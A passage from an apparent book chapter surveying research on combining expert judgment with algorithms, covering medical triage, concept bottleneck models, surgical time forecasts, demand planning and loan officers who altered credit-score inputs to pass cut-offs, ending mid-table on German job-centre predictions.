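*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* applies the method to the patients with gut bleeding whose doctors had done well in matched pairs. The algorithms were all possible small decision trees using the nine items of the Glasgow-Blatchford score and the score itself. Fitted to 2,893 patients, the method produced seven groups. Among the remaining 724 patients, doctors' decisions to admit were still related to bad outcomes within the groups, so the decisions contained information that no small tree could extract.

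But adding those decisions to the prediction barely improved it. The average squared error was 0.1362 with the doctors' decisions and 0.1442 without, a difference well within the margin of error. This may be because the doctors admitted 86% of all patients. A decision that is nearly always yes gives a formula little information, even if the doctor who made it knows a lot. Asking the doctors for a probability might have captured more of what they knew.

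For each of seven groups, the paper also considers admitting everyone, discharging everyone, or leaving the decision to the doctor, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One of them leaves only one group to the doctor and automates 86% of decisions. It catches 97.4% of the patients who have a bad outcome and needlessly admits 53.6% of the others, compared with 77.0% for doctors deciding alone. The paper warns that guidelines recommend catching at least 99%. A hospital could get close to this policy's result without any doctor's opinion, since admitting everyone with a Glasgow-Blatchford score above 2 catches 97% and needlessly admits 57%.

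### Correcting a finding instead of the answer

A radiologist who disagrees with an algorithm often disagrees about something specific, such as whether a white spot on a knee X-ray is a bone spur. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes neural networks that let a person correct that specific finding, which ordinary networks don't allow. The first part of the network scores a list of named findings, called concepts, from the image. The second part calculates the answer from those scores alone. If a person changes the score for bone spurs, the second part recalculates the answer.

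The test of this design used 36,369 records of knee X-rays and ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to predict a grade of arthritis from 0 to 3. Without corrections, the typical error (the root mean squared error) was 0.42 to 0.44, depending on the training method, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. Correcting two of the ten findings cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

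A program, not a radiologist, made these corrections by replacing the network's scores with values that radiologists had already recorded. The experiment therefore assumes that a person would always choose the right finding to correct and always correct it accurately. Radiologists also use these findings to grade the arthritis, so the correct findings contain much of the information that determines the grade. Predicting a later event, such as whether the patient will need a new knee, would be a harder test.

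The effect of corrections also depended on how the network was trained. When its second part had trained on the recorded findings, the network did slightly worse than the others without corrections but better once all ten findings were correct. When training put little weight on getting the findings right, corrections made the answer slightly worse. Such a network can store other clues from the image in the slot labelled "bone spur", a problem called leakage, and entering the true value erases those clues. *Chat-CBM* (2025) found leakage severe enough in one dataset to undermine the effect of corrections.

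Later studies tested these models with real people and found much smaller gains. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each labelled ten skin images with the help of a model that was right on 70% of them. Seven of the 12 made 93 adjustments to the findings. These mostly made the findings more accurate, but only 14 changed the model's answer, and the answers did not improve overall. The doctors who made adjustments were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a real benefit. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model weighted the findings differently from how doctors would, so doctors corrected things the model hardly used.

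Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 705 people recruited online, in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* Some people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and others sorted photos of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items with one of four levels of help from a model that was right on eight of them.

| Help given | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
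|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and six findings | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with corrections allowed | 83% | 83% |

People who could correct the model's findings did almost no better than people who could only see them. About a third of those who could make corrections never did. When they are left out, accuracy on the sparrows rises to 86%, significantly better than with the model's answer alone, but people who bother to correct a model may also be more careful in general. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole improvement, because leaving out people who never made corrections didn't change the results for the emails. They suggest that corrections help when the findings are easy to see, like a striped chest, and the task is unfamiliar. A finding like "time pressure" in an email is more a matter of opinion.

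People changed the model's wrong findings more often than its right ones. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong findings and 5% of the right ones, whereas the simulated radiologist of 2020 fixed every error it was shown. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) presents a method for ranking findings so that a person can check only a few in each case. This would reduce the work, but the person would still have to notice the mistakes.

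In both the dermatology study and the larger one, the person gave the final answer after seeing the model's, so the last step was still clinical combination. A direct test of human findings as inputs would let live users correct the findings, take the model's recalculated answer as final, and compare it with the model's answer before the corrections. Furby and colleagues came closest to this test, with dermatologists, and found no gain.

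### Breast density

Prediction models have used radiologists' judgments of breast density for years. When radiologists read a mammogram, they put the breast into one of four density categories by eye, from almost entirely fatty to extremely dense. Dense tissue raises the risk of cancer and can hide a tumour on the image. Widely used risk models, such as Tyrer-Cuzick and the American Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's model, can combine the category with facts like age and family history.

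The category is rough, and radiologists apply it differently. In a 2016 American study led by Brian Sprague, individual radiologists rated anywhere from 6% to 85% of mammograms as dense. Some radiologists see different kinds of patient, but a gap that large means two radiologists can give the same category to quite different breasts. One fixed weight for the category therefore cannot suit every radiologist, and the same is true of the doctor's opinion in the Wells score.

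An algorithm that takes the image itself as input does not need the density category. In 2019, Adam Yala and colleagues at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital compared four ways of predicting breast cancer over five years. The Tyrer-Cuzick model had an AUC of 0.62, a regression on risk factors including density had 0.67, a neural network that used only the mammogram had 0.68, and a network that used both the mammogram and the risk factors had 0.70. The test included fewer than 4,000 women, so the last three results are too close to rank with confidence.

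In 2023, Vignesh Arasu and colleagues ran a larger comparison on women screened by Kaiser Permanente in northern California. The Consortium's model, with its human-coded density, had an AUC of 0.61 for cancers over the following five years. Five image algorithms scored 0.63 to 0.67, although most had been designed to find existing tumours, not predict new ones. Combining an algorithm with the Consortium's model gave 0.66 to 0.68. In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised Clairity Breast, software that estimates five-year risk from a routine mammogram instead of a list of risk factors.

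The image algorithms are therefore better than the models that use the radiologist's category, though an AUC of 0.67 is still modest. Both studies added the other risk factors all together, so neither shows how much the density category alone adds to the image algorithm. It probably adds very little, because it is a four-level summary of an image the algorithm already has in full. The small gain from the added factors more likely comes from facts that a mammogram doesn't show, such as whether a woman's mother had breast cancer, which a clinic can learn by asking the patient.

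## How to ask for what the model lacks: forecasts of operating times

A hospital can ask a patient about her family history, but finding out what a surgeon knows about tomorrow's operation is harder. If the hospital asks the surgeon how long the operation will take, the answer mixes facts already in the records with facts missing from them, and a model needs only the missing ones.

Hospitals want good estimates of operating times because operating theatres are expensive. If an operation takes less time than planned, the staff wait for the next patient, and if it takes longer, they work overtime or cancel the last patient on the list. Models can make fairly good estimates from records alone. Duke Health's *Algorithm Improves Accuracy of Scheduling Surgeries* (2023) reports that machine-learning models were 13% more accurate than the hospital's human schedulers. But a scheduler has usually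 not examined the patient, while the surgeon may know that an earlier operation left scar tissue or that a trainee will do half the work.

In *Is Expert Input Valuable?*, Ibrahim and Kim (2019) tested whether doctors' forecasts of operating times improve predictions made from data. Using one hospital's records, they compared models built on the doctors' forecasts, on data, and on both. The combined models did best, so the forecasts contained information the data lacked. But simple corrections to the forecasts did about as well, and they need very little data. For example, a hospital could add 15 minutes to every forecast from a surgeon who always underestimates.

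### The forecast and the adjustment

People are usually asked for a **direct forecast** of how long an operation will take. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, suggest asking instead for a **private information adjustment**, which is how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for what the person knows and the algorithm does not use. In both cases, the answer becomes an input to the algorithm.

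Suppose an algorithm predicts 120 minutes for a hernia repair, based on the type of operation, the patient's age and weight, and the surgeon's past times. The surgeon thinks that scar tissue will add 20 minutes. To give a direct forecast, she has to estimate how long she would usually take with a patient like this and then add the 20. Her estimate of the usual time might be 105 minutes one day and 130 another, so she might say 125 or 150. Neither forecast shows how much of the difference from 120 comes from the scar tissue and how much from her memory. If the hospital asks her for an adjustment to the algorithm's prediction instead, she can say "20 minutes more" without estimating the usual time.

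In their models of this process, Ibrahim and colleagues separate the random errors people make with public information, meaning the data that the algorithm also uses, from those they make with their private information. They prove that when people make random errors, asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions than asking for the direct forecast. The advantage grows with errors on public information and shrinks with errors on private information.

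The two questions work equally well if the person is perfectly consistent, even if she is consistently wrong. Suppose the surgeon always thinks that operations take 10% less time than the algorithm predicts. When it predicts 120 minutes, she starts from 108, adds 20 for the scar tissue and says 128. An algorithm that has learned this habit from past cases can subtract 108 and recover the 20, but not if her starting point varies from day to day for no reason. Similarly, a formula with the same cues as the judges of job candidates whom Kuncel and colleagues describe can correct for their wrong weights but not their inconsistency.

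### A worked example

Let the length of an operation be *A* + *P*, where *A* is the part the algorithm predicts from the records and *P* is the part that depends on what only the surgeon knows. Across operations, *P* averages zero and has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 minutes. The surgeon's random errors have a standard deviation of 10 minutes when she estimates *A* and 5 minutes when she estimates *P*. *P* and the two errors are independent of one another.

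Without the surgeon's input, the algorithm has no information about *P*, so its typical error is 10 minutes. If she gives a direct forecast, the algorithm can subtract *A*, which leaves *P* plus both of her errors. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent errors add, so the combined error has a variance of 10² + 5² = 125. Her adjustment is *P* plus only the smaller error, which has a variance of 25.

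If *P* has variance *s*² and her report has error variance *v*, the best weight for the report is *s*² / (*s*² + *v*), and the typical error that remains is

√(*s*² × *v* / (*s*² + *v*)).

The direct forecast gets a weight of 100/225, or 0.44, which leaves an error of √(100 × 125 / 225), or about 7.5 minutes. The adjustment gets a weight of 0.8, which leaves an error of √(100 × 25 / 125), or about 4.5 minutes. In practice, unforeseeable events such as heavy bleeding would add to all of these errors.

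Changing the surgeon's errors reproduces the pattern that Ibrahim and colleagues prove.

| Surgeon's error on public part | Surgeon's error on private part | Remaining error, direct forecast | Remaining error, adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 9.1 | 8.9 |

When she makes no error on the public part, the two questions are equivalent. Doubling her usual error on that part widens the gap between them from 3 minutes to 4.5. When her private judgement is poor, the gap almost disappears because neither answer helps much.

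The example also shows how experts who predict worse than an algorithm can still improve it, as Alur and colleagues argue. If the hospital replaced the algorithm's forecast with the surgeon's, the typical error would rise from 10 minutes to √125, or about 11. Using her forecast as an input with a weight of 0.44 cuts the error to 7.5 minutes.

### What the surgeon has to know about the algorithm

Ibrahim and colleagues ran controlled experiments with students and with workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and the results supported their predictions. An experimenter can decide exactly which facts the algorithm uses and tell people what they are, but a surgeon may have only a vague idea of what it uses.

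This matters because people making the adjustment are supposed to leave out whatever the algorithm already takes into account. A surgeon who doesn't know that the algorithm uses the patient's weight may add 15 minutes for obesity, which the algorithm has already counted. Fügener and Schiffels (2021) outlined a study of doctors who receive an AI's prediction of an operation's length before making their own. They note that people in this situation usually give too much weight to their own estimates, perhaps because they don't know what the algorithm takes into account. Telling doctors which information the prediction includes could help, they suggest.

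A direct forecast also keeps its meaning when the algorithm changes. If the hospital starts to record whether a trainee will operate, surgeons should stop adjusting for it. Until they do, the weight fitted to their old adjustments will be wrong. Many hospitals also have years of surgeons' forecasts on file from planning the day, but they would have to start collecting adjustments from scratch. A hospital could reasonably fit a model to the old forecasts first and switch to adjustments once it has enough of them.

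Neither question covers a mistake in the data. If a clerk has entered the wrong operation, the surgeon's knowledge of scar tissue won't fix the forecast. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) notes that human adjustments can help when an algorithm's forecast is deficient, as well as when the person knows something the algorithm lacks. Correcting the entry would be best, but if there is no time for that, an override is a good option.

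### Averaging at a constant weight

Hospitals and firms more often show people the algorithm's forecast and let them change it. To do this well, a person should change the forecast only when she has something to add. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people actually average their own forecast with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight every time. They call this naïve advice weighting.

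Suppose the algorithm predicts 120 minutes for each of two operations, and the surgeon always averages its forecast with her own. She knows of nothing unusual about the first patient but misjudges the usual time as 100 minutes, so she settles on 110 when she should have stayed at 120. She knows that the second patient's scar tissue will add 40 minutes, so she forecasts 160 and settles on 140, which is 20 minutes too short.

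In the first experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people predicted demand for 20 products online while seeing the algorithm's predictions. They tended to average in this way, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which facts the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even though they still couldn't see how it combined those facts. In a third, steering people to change the algorithm's prediction only on the basis of their private information, instead of averaging, cut the error by 34%.

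With this remedy, people provide almost the same thing as in the private information adjustment, but their number becomes final without a formula to weight it. In the worked example, this makes little difference if the surgeon judges scar tissue well. Adding her adjustment at face value leaves an error of 5 minutes, compared with 4.5 at the best weight. But if her error on the private part is 20 minutes, adding her adjustment at face value leaves an error of 20 minutes, compared with 8.9 at the best weight. A hospital that does not know how good its surgeons' private judgements are therefore has more reason to use a formula.

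A constant weight does harm mainly when people know something special about only some of the cases. In the worked example, always giving the surgeon's forecast a weight of one half leaves an error of 7.5 minutes, almost the same as the best weight. Now suppose that she knows something unusual about only one operation in four, and that its effect has a standard deviation of 20 minutes in those cases. The overall spread of *P* is still 10 minutes, and the best constant weight still leaves an error of 7.5. If she also ticks a box when she knows something unusual, the formula can give her forecast a weight of 0.76 in those cases and zero in the others, and the error falls to 4.9. If she ticks it honestly, the box is nearly as useful here as a well-judged adjustment was in the original example.

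People also make mistakes when their own information overlaps with the algorithm's. If a surgeon and the algorithm both rely on her past times, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* uses the term "correlation neglect" for the failure to account for this overlap. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found signs of it in an experiment with professional radiologists. Giving them an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its predictions as independent of what they already knew.

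Agarwal and Moehring (2025), studying fact-checking, trace people's weak response to an AI mostly to overconfidence in their own information, and less to distrust of the AI. The best policy they find lets the AI decide when it is confident and gives the uncertain cases to people, who also see its prediction. Showing them the prediction adds a negligible amount over dividing the cases alone. This policy might suit operating times less well, since an algorithm can be confident about a routine hernia repair when its inputs omit the scar tissue.

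### Forecasts as inputs to a language model

Researchers have begun to give human forecasts to language models, which can use them without a fitted weight. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), three models from the DeepSeek R1 family judged how a forecast should change after new information arrived. Adding the human forecasters' current average to the prompt did not measurably improve the models' judgments. That average is a direct forecast, so the models had to work out which part of it was new, and nobody had used past questions to estimate how much weight it deserved.

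Byun and Wilder tried prompts that anticipate people's errors. One gives the model a summary of human forecasts and asks it to estimate how far off they are, then correct them by twice that amount. If people give an event a 50% chance and the model estimates 60%, it reports 70%, and anyone who averages 50% and 70% equally arrives at 60%. This would help only as long as people keep giving the model's forecast a weight of one half. Someone who came to trust the model and copied its answer would be as wrong as before, in the opposite direction.

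### Demand planners

Companies that supply shops have used a similar arrangement for decades. Software forecasts the sales of each product from past sales, and a planner changes the forecast to allow for things like a coming promotion. The company records the software's forecast, the planner's change and the eventual sales, which is enough to estimate how much weight the changes deserve.

Planners may change a forecast for reasons other than having information the model lacks. *Human judgment*, a chapter in a textbook on demand forecasting, reports that people are more likely to discount a forecast if they believe it came from a statistical model rather than a person. They also forgive a human expert's errors more readily than an algorithm's. In laboratory experiments, people were more likely to accept the software's forecast if they could choose from several models.

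In 2009, Robert Fildes and colleagues published a study of more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Large changes tended to help, but small ones often did harm, perhaps because planners were tinkering without real information. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic. The researchers then built models to remove these biases.

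A formula can allow for such patterns by weighting upward and downward changes separately. If the software forecasts sales of 1,000 boxes and the planner raises this to 1,300, but planners' past increases have been twice as large as they should have been, the formula predicts 1,150. It might apply nearly all of a 300-box cut.

Planners' forecasts can also improve a model when the formula for combining the two is very crude. In 1990, Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch studied managers' forecasts of catalogue fashion sales and of how many customers would redeem coupons. Combining model and manager explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in results than the better of the two alone, and they recommended weighting the two equally. This is consistent with the experiments on averaging, because a fixed weight can beat both the model and the manager and still do worse than a weight that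 depends on what the manager knows about each case.

How firms use the planner's forecast also matters. In 2000, Paul Goodwin compared ways of combining people's forecasts with statistical ones, in a laboratory experiment and two field studies where only the people had information beyond past sales. Correcting the biases in their forecasts was usually enough, and combining the corrected forecasts with a statistical one added little, much as in the hospital data on operating times. Rebekah Brau, John Aloysius and Enno Siemsen (2023) found, in a laboratory experiment and a field study, that using planners' judgement as an ordinary model input gave less accurate predictions than human-guided learning, which uses the judgement to train the model by repeatedly reweighting it against the model's own predictions.

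### A slider for lenders

Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta (2020) ran a randomised field experiment on an AI-based lending platform. Only some lenders got a slider that let them adjust the platform's machine-generated assessment of a borrower. The researchers report that letting lenders use their discretion improved on the machine's assessment alone.

A slider resembles the private information adjustment because the lender starts from the model's number and chooses how far to move it. But the lender's change counts in full, as in an override. The experiment is therefore good evidence that lenders have information the model lacks, though it doesn't show how much predictions would improve if a formula gave their changes a fitted weight. The platform could estimate that weight by comparing past slider movements with how borrowers later repaid.

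That estimate would hold only while lenders kept moving the slider for the same reasons. These lenders were lending their own money, so a misleading adjustment would mostly have hurt them. A loan officer who earns a bonus for each approved loan has less reason to be careful, and some have changed the inputs to a credit score until they got the score they wanted. Surgeons may also be tempted to give misleading estimates, since predicting shorter operations can let them fit another patient into the day.

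## Loan officers who change the inputs to a credit score

Banks store what their loan officers enter and know which borrowers later default, so lending provides some of the best evidence on strategic reporting.

Economists who study banks divide what a lender knows into hard and soft information. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, describe **hard information** as figures that mean the same thing to everyone, whoever collected them, such as a firm's sales or a borrower's payment record. **Soft information** is a personal impression, such as a sense that a shop owner is honest, and its meaning depends on who formed it and how. A bank can record the impression as a number, but a 3 for honesty is hard information only if every loan officer means the same thing by a 3.

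Turning what people observe into a score usually loses some information. In the nineteenth century, American credit agencies collected facts and rumours about firms from local merchants, lawyers and bankers. They reduced these to two published ratings, one for wealth and one for ability and willingness to pay, so that distant sellers could give credit to strangers. For an extra fee, a subscriber could visit the agency and read the full report. Liberti and Petersen note that the reports predicted business failures better than the ratings.

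A bank's internal rating, which estimates how likely a borrower is to default, can combine the borrower's records with a loan officer's judgment. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that six Swiss regional banks share for rating small firms from 1 (most likely to default) to 8. The model first calculates a score from a firm's accounts, age and repayment history. The loan officer then answers seven questions about the firm's management and prospects, marking each as below average, average or above average. These answers don't affect the rating of firms with a weak first score, and they count for more the higher the first score is. The loan officer can then override the rating by giving a written reason.

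### A rating without impressions

A bank that distrusts its loan officers' impressions can leave them out of its credit scores. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) uses almost a quarter of a million consumer loan applications to study a bank that did this. An earlier version, *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), describes the procedure in detail.

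A large European bank rated loan applicants from 1 (best) to 24. The rating combined an outside credit score, personal facts such as age, the applicant's history with the bank, and a financial score based on income, costs, assets and debts. A loan officer entered the data and requested a rating. If the rating was worse than a cut-off, the system rejected the application. The officer couldn't override the rejection or add an impression of the applicant, but could change the data and request another rating.

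Officers earned a fixed salary and a bonus of up to 25% of that salary. The bonus grew with the volume of loans they made and did not depend on whether borrowers repaid. A better rating raised the fee for a loan slightly, but getting a loan approved was worth about 20 times as much as improving its rating by one notch. Managers ranked the officers against each other at least once a week.

The bank's official records kept only the last set of data for each application, but a little-used risk-management system stored every attempt, generally without the officers' knowledge. Berg and colleagues used its records to follow 442,255 attempts on 242,011 applications between May 2008 and June 2010.

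In one of these, from May 2009, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000. The loan officer entered debts of €23,000 and a net income of €1,900 a month, and the system returned a score of 12, which missed the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which brought the score to 11. The officer then rejected the application by hand and entered debts of €19,000, which failed again. Finally, the officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and granted the loan, a step for which it is hard to think of an honest reason.

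Most cases are less blatant, and an officer who enters new figures may be correcting a mistake. But typing errors should not depend on where the bank sets its cut-off. On 1 January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 without changing the officers' sales targets, and the extra attempts shifted to the new cut-off.

| | Cut-off at 14 (2008) | Cut-off at 11 (2009–2010) |
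|---|---|---|
| Average attempts if the first rating was at the cut-off | 2.09 | 1.93 |
| Average attempts if the first rating was one notch worse | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Defaults within a year at the cut-off rating, one or two attempts | 7.09% | 7.83% |
| Defaults within a year at the cut-off rating, more than two attempts | 12.15% | 10.11% |

An application first rated 12 passed in 2008 but failed in 2009, and officers made 0.83 more attempts on average at such applications after the change. For applications first rated 15 or worse, which were now further from passing, the number of attempts mostly fell.

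The officers changed the inputs they could edit. Applications that failed on the first attempt had improved by 0.61 rating notches on average by the last attempt, compared with 0.02 notches for applications that passed the first time. The improvement came from the financial score, while the outside credit score and the customer's history with the bank hardly changed. Officers also made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account records that officers could not edit.

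Defaults provide the other test of whether the last figures were corrections. If they were, borrowers with the same final rating should default about equally often, however many attempts the rating took. At the cut-off, default rates differed with the number of attempts, as the lower half of the table shows. At ratings a few notches better, where an officer had nothing to gain from another attempt, the difference was negligible. Berg and colleagues found that the first rating predicted default and that the change between the first and last ratings did not improve the prediction. The new figures were therefore, on the whole, no better as information than the original ones.

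Loans also defaulted more often when the attempts came in quick succession, and when the officer had lowered the customer's recorded costs or debts. Officers need a document to add income but can leave out a debt without any paperwork.

Counting attempts probably understates the manipulation. Experienced officers' loans defaulted more often even after allowing for the number of attempts, and Berg and colleagues suspect that these officers knew which figures to change and needed fewer tries. Their 2020 article reports that manipulation was widespread, that low-performing officers did more of it towards the end of the year, and that the volume incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

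After the bank took away its officers' discretion over lending decisions, they changed the data instead. Child welfare caseworkers who cannot overrule their algorithm have done much the same. An open override at least leaves a record that the bank can compare with later defaults, whereas a false debt of €10,000 looks like any other. When the bank next refits its model, the false figures will also cause it to give debts too little weight for honest applicants.

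Every officer worked under the same ban on overrides, so the study doesn't show how much of the manipulation the ban caused. Officers with the same bonus might have changed the data even if they could have overruled the system. The hard cut-off clearly mattered. Liberti and Petersen argue that a transparent rule based on numbers works only if changing the numbers is more trouble than the better result is worth. A lender can keep the rule secret, but at this bank any officer could find the cut-off by trying different inputs.

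### When pay depends on volume

Loan officers can distort soft information more easily than a salary slip, so one might expect paying them by volume to make it unreliable. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested this by paying bank loan officers in India to judge real loan applications from a large bank's files. Across more than 14,000 decisions, some pay schemes rewarded every approval, while others rewarded approving loans that were repaid or also penalised approving loans that went bad.

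Officers who were paid for volume rated applicants as safer by up to 0.3 standard deviations, whether the loan was good or bad. They rated everything more generously, from the borrower's character to how easily the firm's income covered its interest payments. But the ratings still strongly predicted default under every pay scheme.

If ratings normally have a standard deviation of 10 points, the inflation is at most 3 points. A bank can subtract a bias that is the same for every borrower, but the inflation becomes a problem when the bank compares ratings from officers who are paid differently. A 63 from an officer on commission may mean the same risk as a 60 from a salaried officer, so a portfolio can look safer only because of how the bank pays its staff.

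The officers in this experiment were paid based only on which loans they approved, so they gained nothing from the ratings themselves. Cole and colleagues suggest that people who want to approve a loan dislike thinking of it as bad and therefore persuade themselves that it is sound. Unlike strategic reporting, this wishful thinking may not be a choice, and threatening to punish false reports would do little to stop it.

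Volume pay can also lead officers to ignore what they know. In 2005, a large American bank moved about half of its small-business loan officers in New England to a new scheme that paid 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus depended on the dollar amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how fast the officer decided. The others kept their fixed salaries. *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) reports that officers on the new scheme made 31% more new loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 24%.

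On paper, the new loans looked no worse than the old ones, and the officers' own average risk ratings did not change. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers had begun approving applications that looked good on paper despite unfavourable soft information. They infer this by elimination, because researchers cannot observe impressions that officers never wrote down. The bank assigned officers to the scheme according to which of two old computer systems held their staff records, not at random, but the two groups had handled similar applications with similar results the year before.

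Agarwal and Ben-David (2012), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, found that outside credit scores predicted default well for loans made by salaried officers but not for loans made by officers on the bonus scheme. They trace much of this difference to loan size. A default model they fitted to the loans still worked for amounts in the usual range but failed for the larger loans that the bonus encouraged. A change in pay can therefore spoil a model's predictions even if nobody enters a false figure. They report that the bank dropped its plan to extend the scheme in 2006 and put everyone back on a fixed salary.

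### Making one officer answerable

Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, studied reforms in 2002 and 2003 that gave individual loan officers at Chinese banks authority over lending. According to a working-paper version based on one large state-owned bank, the reforms also made these officers more accountable for the results. After the reforms, the bank's internal rating better predicted both a loan's interest rate and its outcome.

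The same officers were still judging borrowers, so it seems they could have produced better ratings all along but lacked a reason to. But their authority and accountability changed at the same time, soon after China joined the World Trade Organization, so we can't tell from this result whether they worked harder because they could be blamed or because their opinions now counted.

### A second pair of eyes

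Banks often have a second person check a loan officer's rating. At the Swiss banks, about 77% of the 10,568 ratings that Brown and colleagues examined needed approval from a credit officer, whose pay did not depend on lending volume. The banks' rules based this requirement on the loan officer's rank and the sum at stake, so loan officers knew in advance which ratings would be checked.

Loan officers rated firms more generously when a credit officer had to approve the rating. About one in five of these ratings was a notch higher than it would otherwise have been. Credit officers reversed roughly one override in six but almost never changed the answers to the seven questions, probably because an override is more conspicuous than an "above average" for management. Loan officers with more experience of the system had apparently noticed this, since they mostly inflated the answers, while newer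 ones mostly used overrides. The banks had not randomised the checks, and the firms whose ratings needed approval were larger, but the pattern also held when Brown and colleagues compared banks that checked nearly everything with banks that checked almost nothing.

Although these officers could openly overrule the model, they still manipulated the inputs when that was less likely to attract attention than an override.

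The inflated ratings still helped predict default. For two of the banks, Brown and colleagues could check 3,889 ratings against later defaults, and there were 161 defaults. Among firms with weak accounts, about 12.5% defaulted within a year, and a firm whose rating had been raised one notch by its loan officer was about 4 percentage points less likely to default. This held equally for ratings that needed approval and those that did not. The credit officers' corrections, however, were unrelated to default.

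The seven answers have no effect when a firm's accounts are weak, so all of these useful upgrades were overrides, the changes that credit officers were most likely to reverse. The banks could have treated the override as one more input and estimated its weight from past defaults, instead of having a colleague guess which overrides to believe. However, Liberti and Petersen cite a 2013 study by Degryse, Liberti, Mosk and Ongena in which soft information improved predictions of default beyond public data such as financial statements, but officers' discretionary actions did not.

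Checks worked much better at a European mortgage lender. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, analysed 76,372 applications to a bank where risk managers on fixed salaries had to approve the riskier loans. They never met the applicants, but they read the documents, asked the loan officer questions and could refuse the loan. In one case, a risk manager turned down a couple's application to buy an old house because nobody had budgeted for the repairs it clearly needed. Berg estimates that the risk managers cut defaults by more than half, based on comparisons of loans just above and below the threshold for a check, and of loans before and after the bank widened its checks in 2009. He used the figures that officers had first entered, because officers might have changed them later to avoid a check.

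The managers refused only about a fifth of the applications they saw. For those refusals alone to halve defaults, the rejected applicants would have had to default about six times as often as the accepted ones. So some of the drop probably came from loan officers who prepared applications more carefully or did not send in the worst ones.

Brown and colleagues tested whether a reviewer's changes to a rating improved its accuracy, while Berg tested whether a reviewer's power to refuse loans reduced bad loans. A reviewer who has never met the borrower has little basis for correcting an impression of the borrower's management, but can notice that a repair bill is missing.

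### Paying, checking and keeping the attempts

Paying loan officers for repayment rather than volume worked as a remedy in the Indian experiment. Officers who gained from good loans and lost from bad ones examined applications more carefully, and profit per loan rose by up to 3.5% of the median loan size, whereas volume pay lowered it by up to 5%. But when Cole and colleagues delayed the payments by three months, officers' effort fell by 5% to 14%. Banks have to wait a year or more to learn whether a loan was good, and no officer could cover the loss on a bad one.

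Routine paperwork checks offer limited protection. The bank that Berg and colleagues studied kept copies of salary certificates and inspected a random sample. The American bank excluded officers from the bonus if more than 5% of their approvals turned out to be unsatisfactory. Neither measure prevented the rise in defaults, and a sample of documents will rarely reveal a debt that the officer left out. A bank could do more by taking debts directly from a credit register and asking loan officers only for information that no register contains.

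The bank could also save every attempt and show them all to whoever reviews the loan, who should call a customer whose recorded debts fell by €13,000 in a few minutes. Making the number of attempts an input to the rating would be less effective, because officers who knew about it could work out the figures they needed before typing anything in.

Accountability can also backfire, because a loan officer who answers for a rating has a reason to defend it. Berg cites research in which officers who had covered a borrower for years were reluctant to report bad news that would reflect poorly on their earlier judgement, and rotating officers between borrowers helped. A different officer should therefore sometimes update the rating, even though they will know the borrower less well.

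## Job centres in Germany, Poland and Austria

Job centres face much the same problem as lenders. They want to know early which newly unemployed people will still be out of work in six months, so that they can offer them training or closer support. Their records contain a person's age, education and past jobs, but not whether she has a promising interview next week or has stopped looking. The jobseeker knows this, and her adviser may learn it by talking to her. Researchers in Germany measured how much this knowledge improves a model's predictions. Poland turned it into points in a score, while Austria kept it out of the score and told advisers to take it into account themselves.

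### Three predictions for the same people

*Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compared three predictions for each of 1,158 people who had become unemployed in five German regions between August 2012 and January 2013. Four to six weeks into their unemployment, these people told an interviewer how likely they thought they were, from 0% to 100%, to find a job in the next six months. Their advisers, who typically spent about 50 minutes with a new client, had recorded whether they expected each person to find work within six months. The third prediction came from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, each grown on a different random part of the data. The researchers trained it on 29,130 people who had become unemployed in the same regions a year earlier, using facts such as education, past wages and up to seven years of work history.

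| Source of the prediction | Share expected to find work | Share of predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 67% | 64.7% |
| Jobseekers | 80% | 63.0% |
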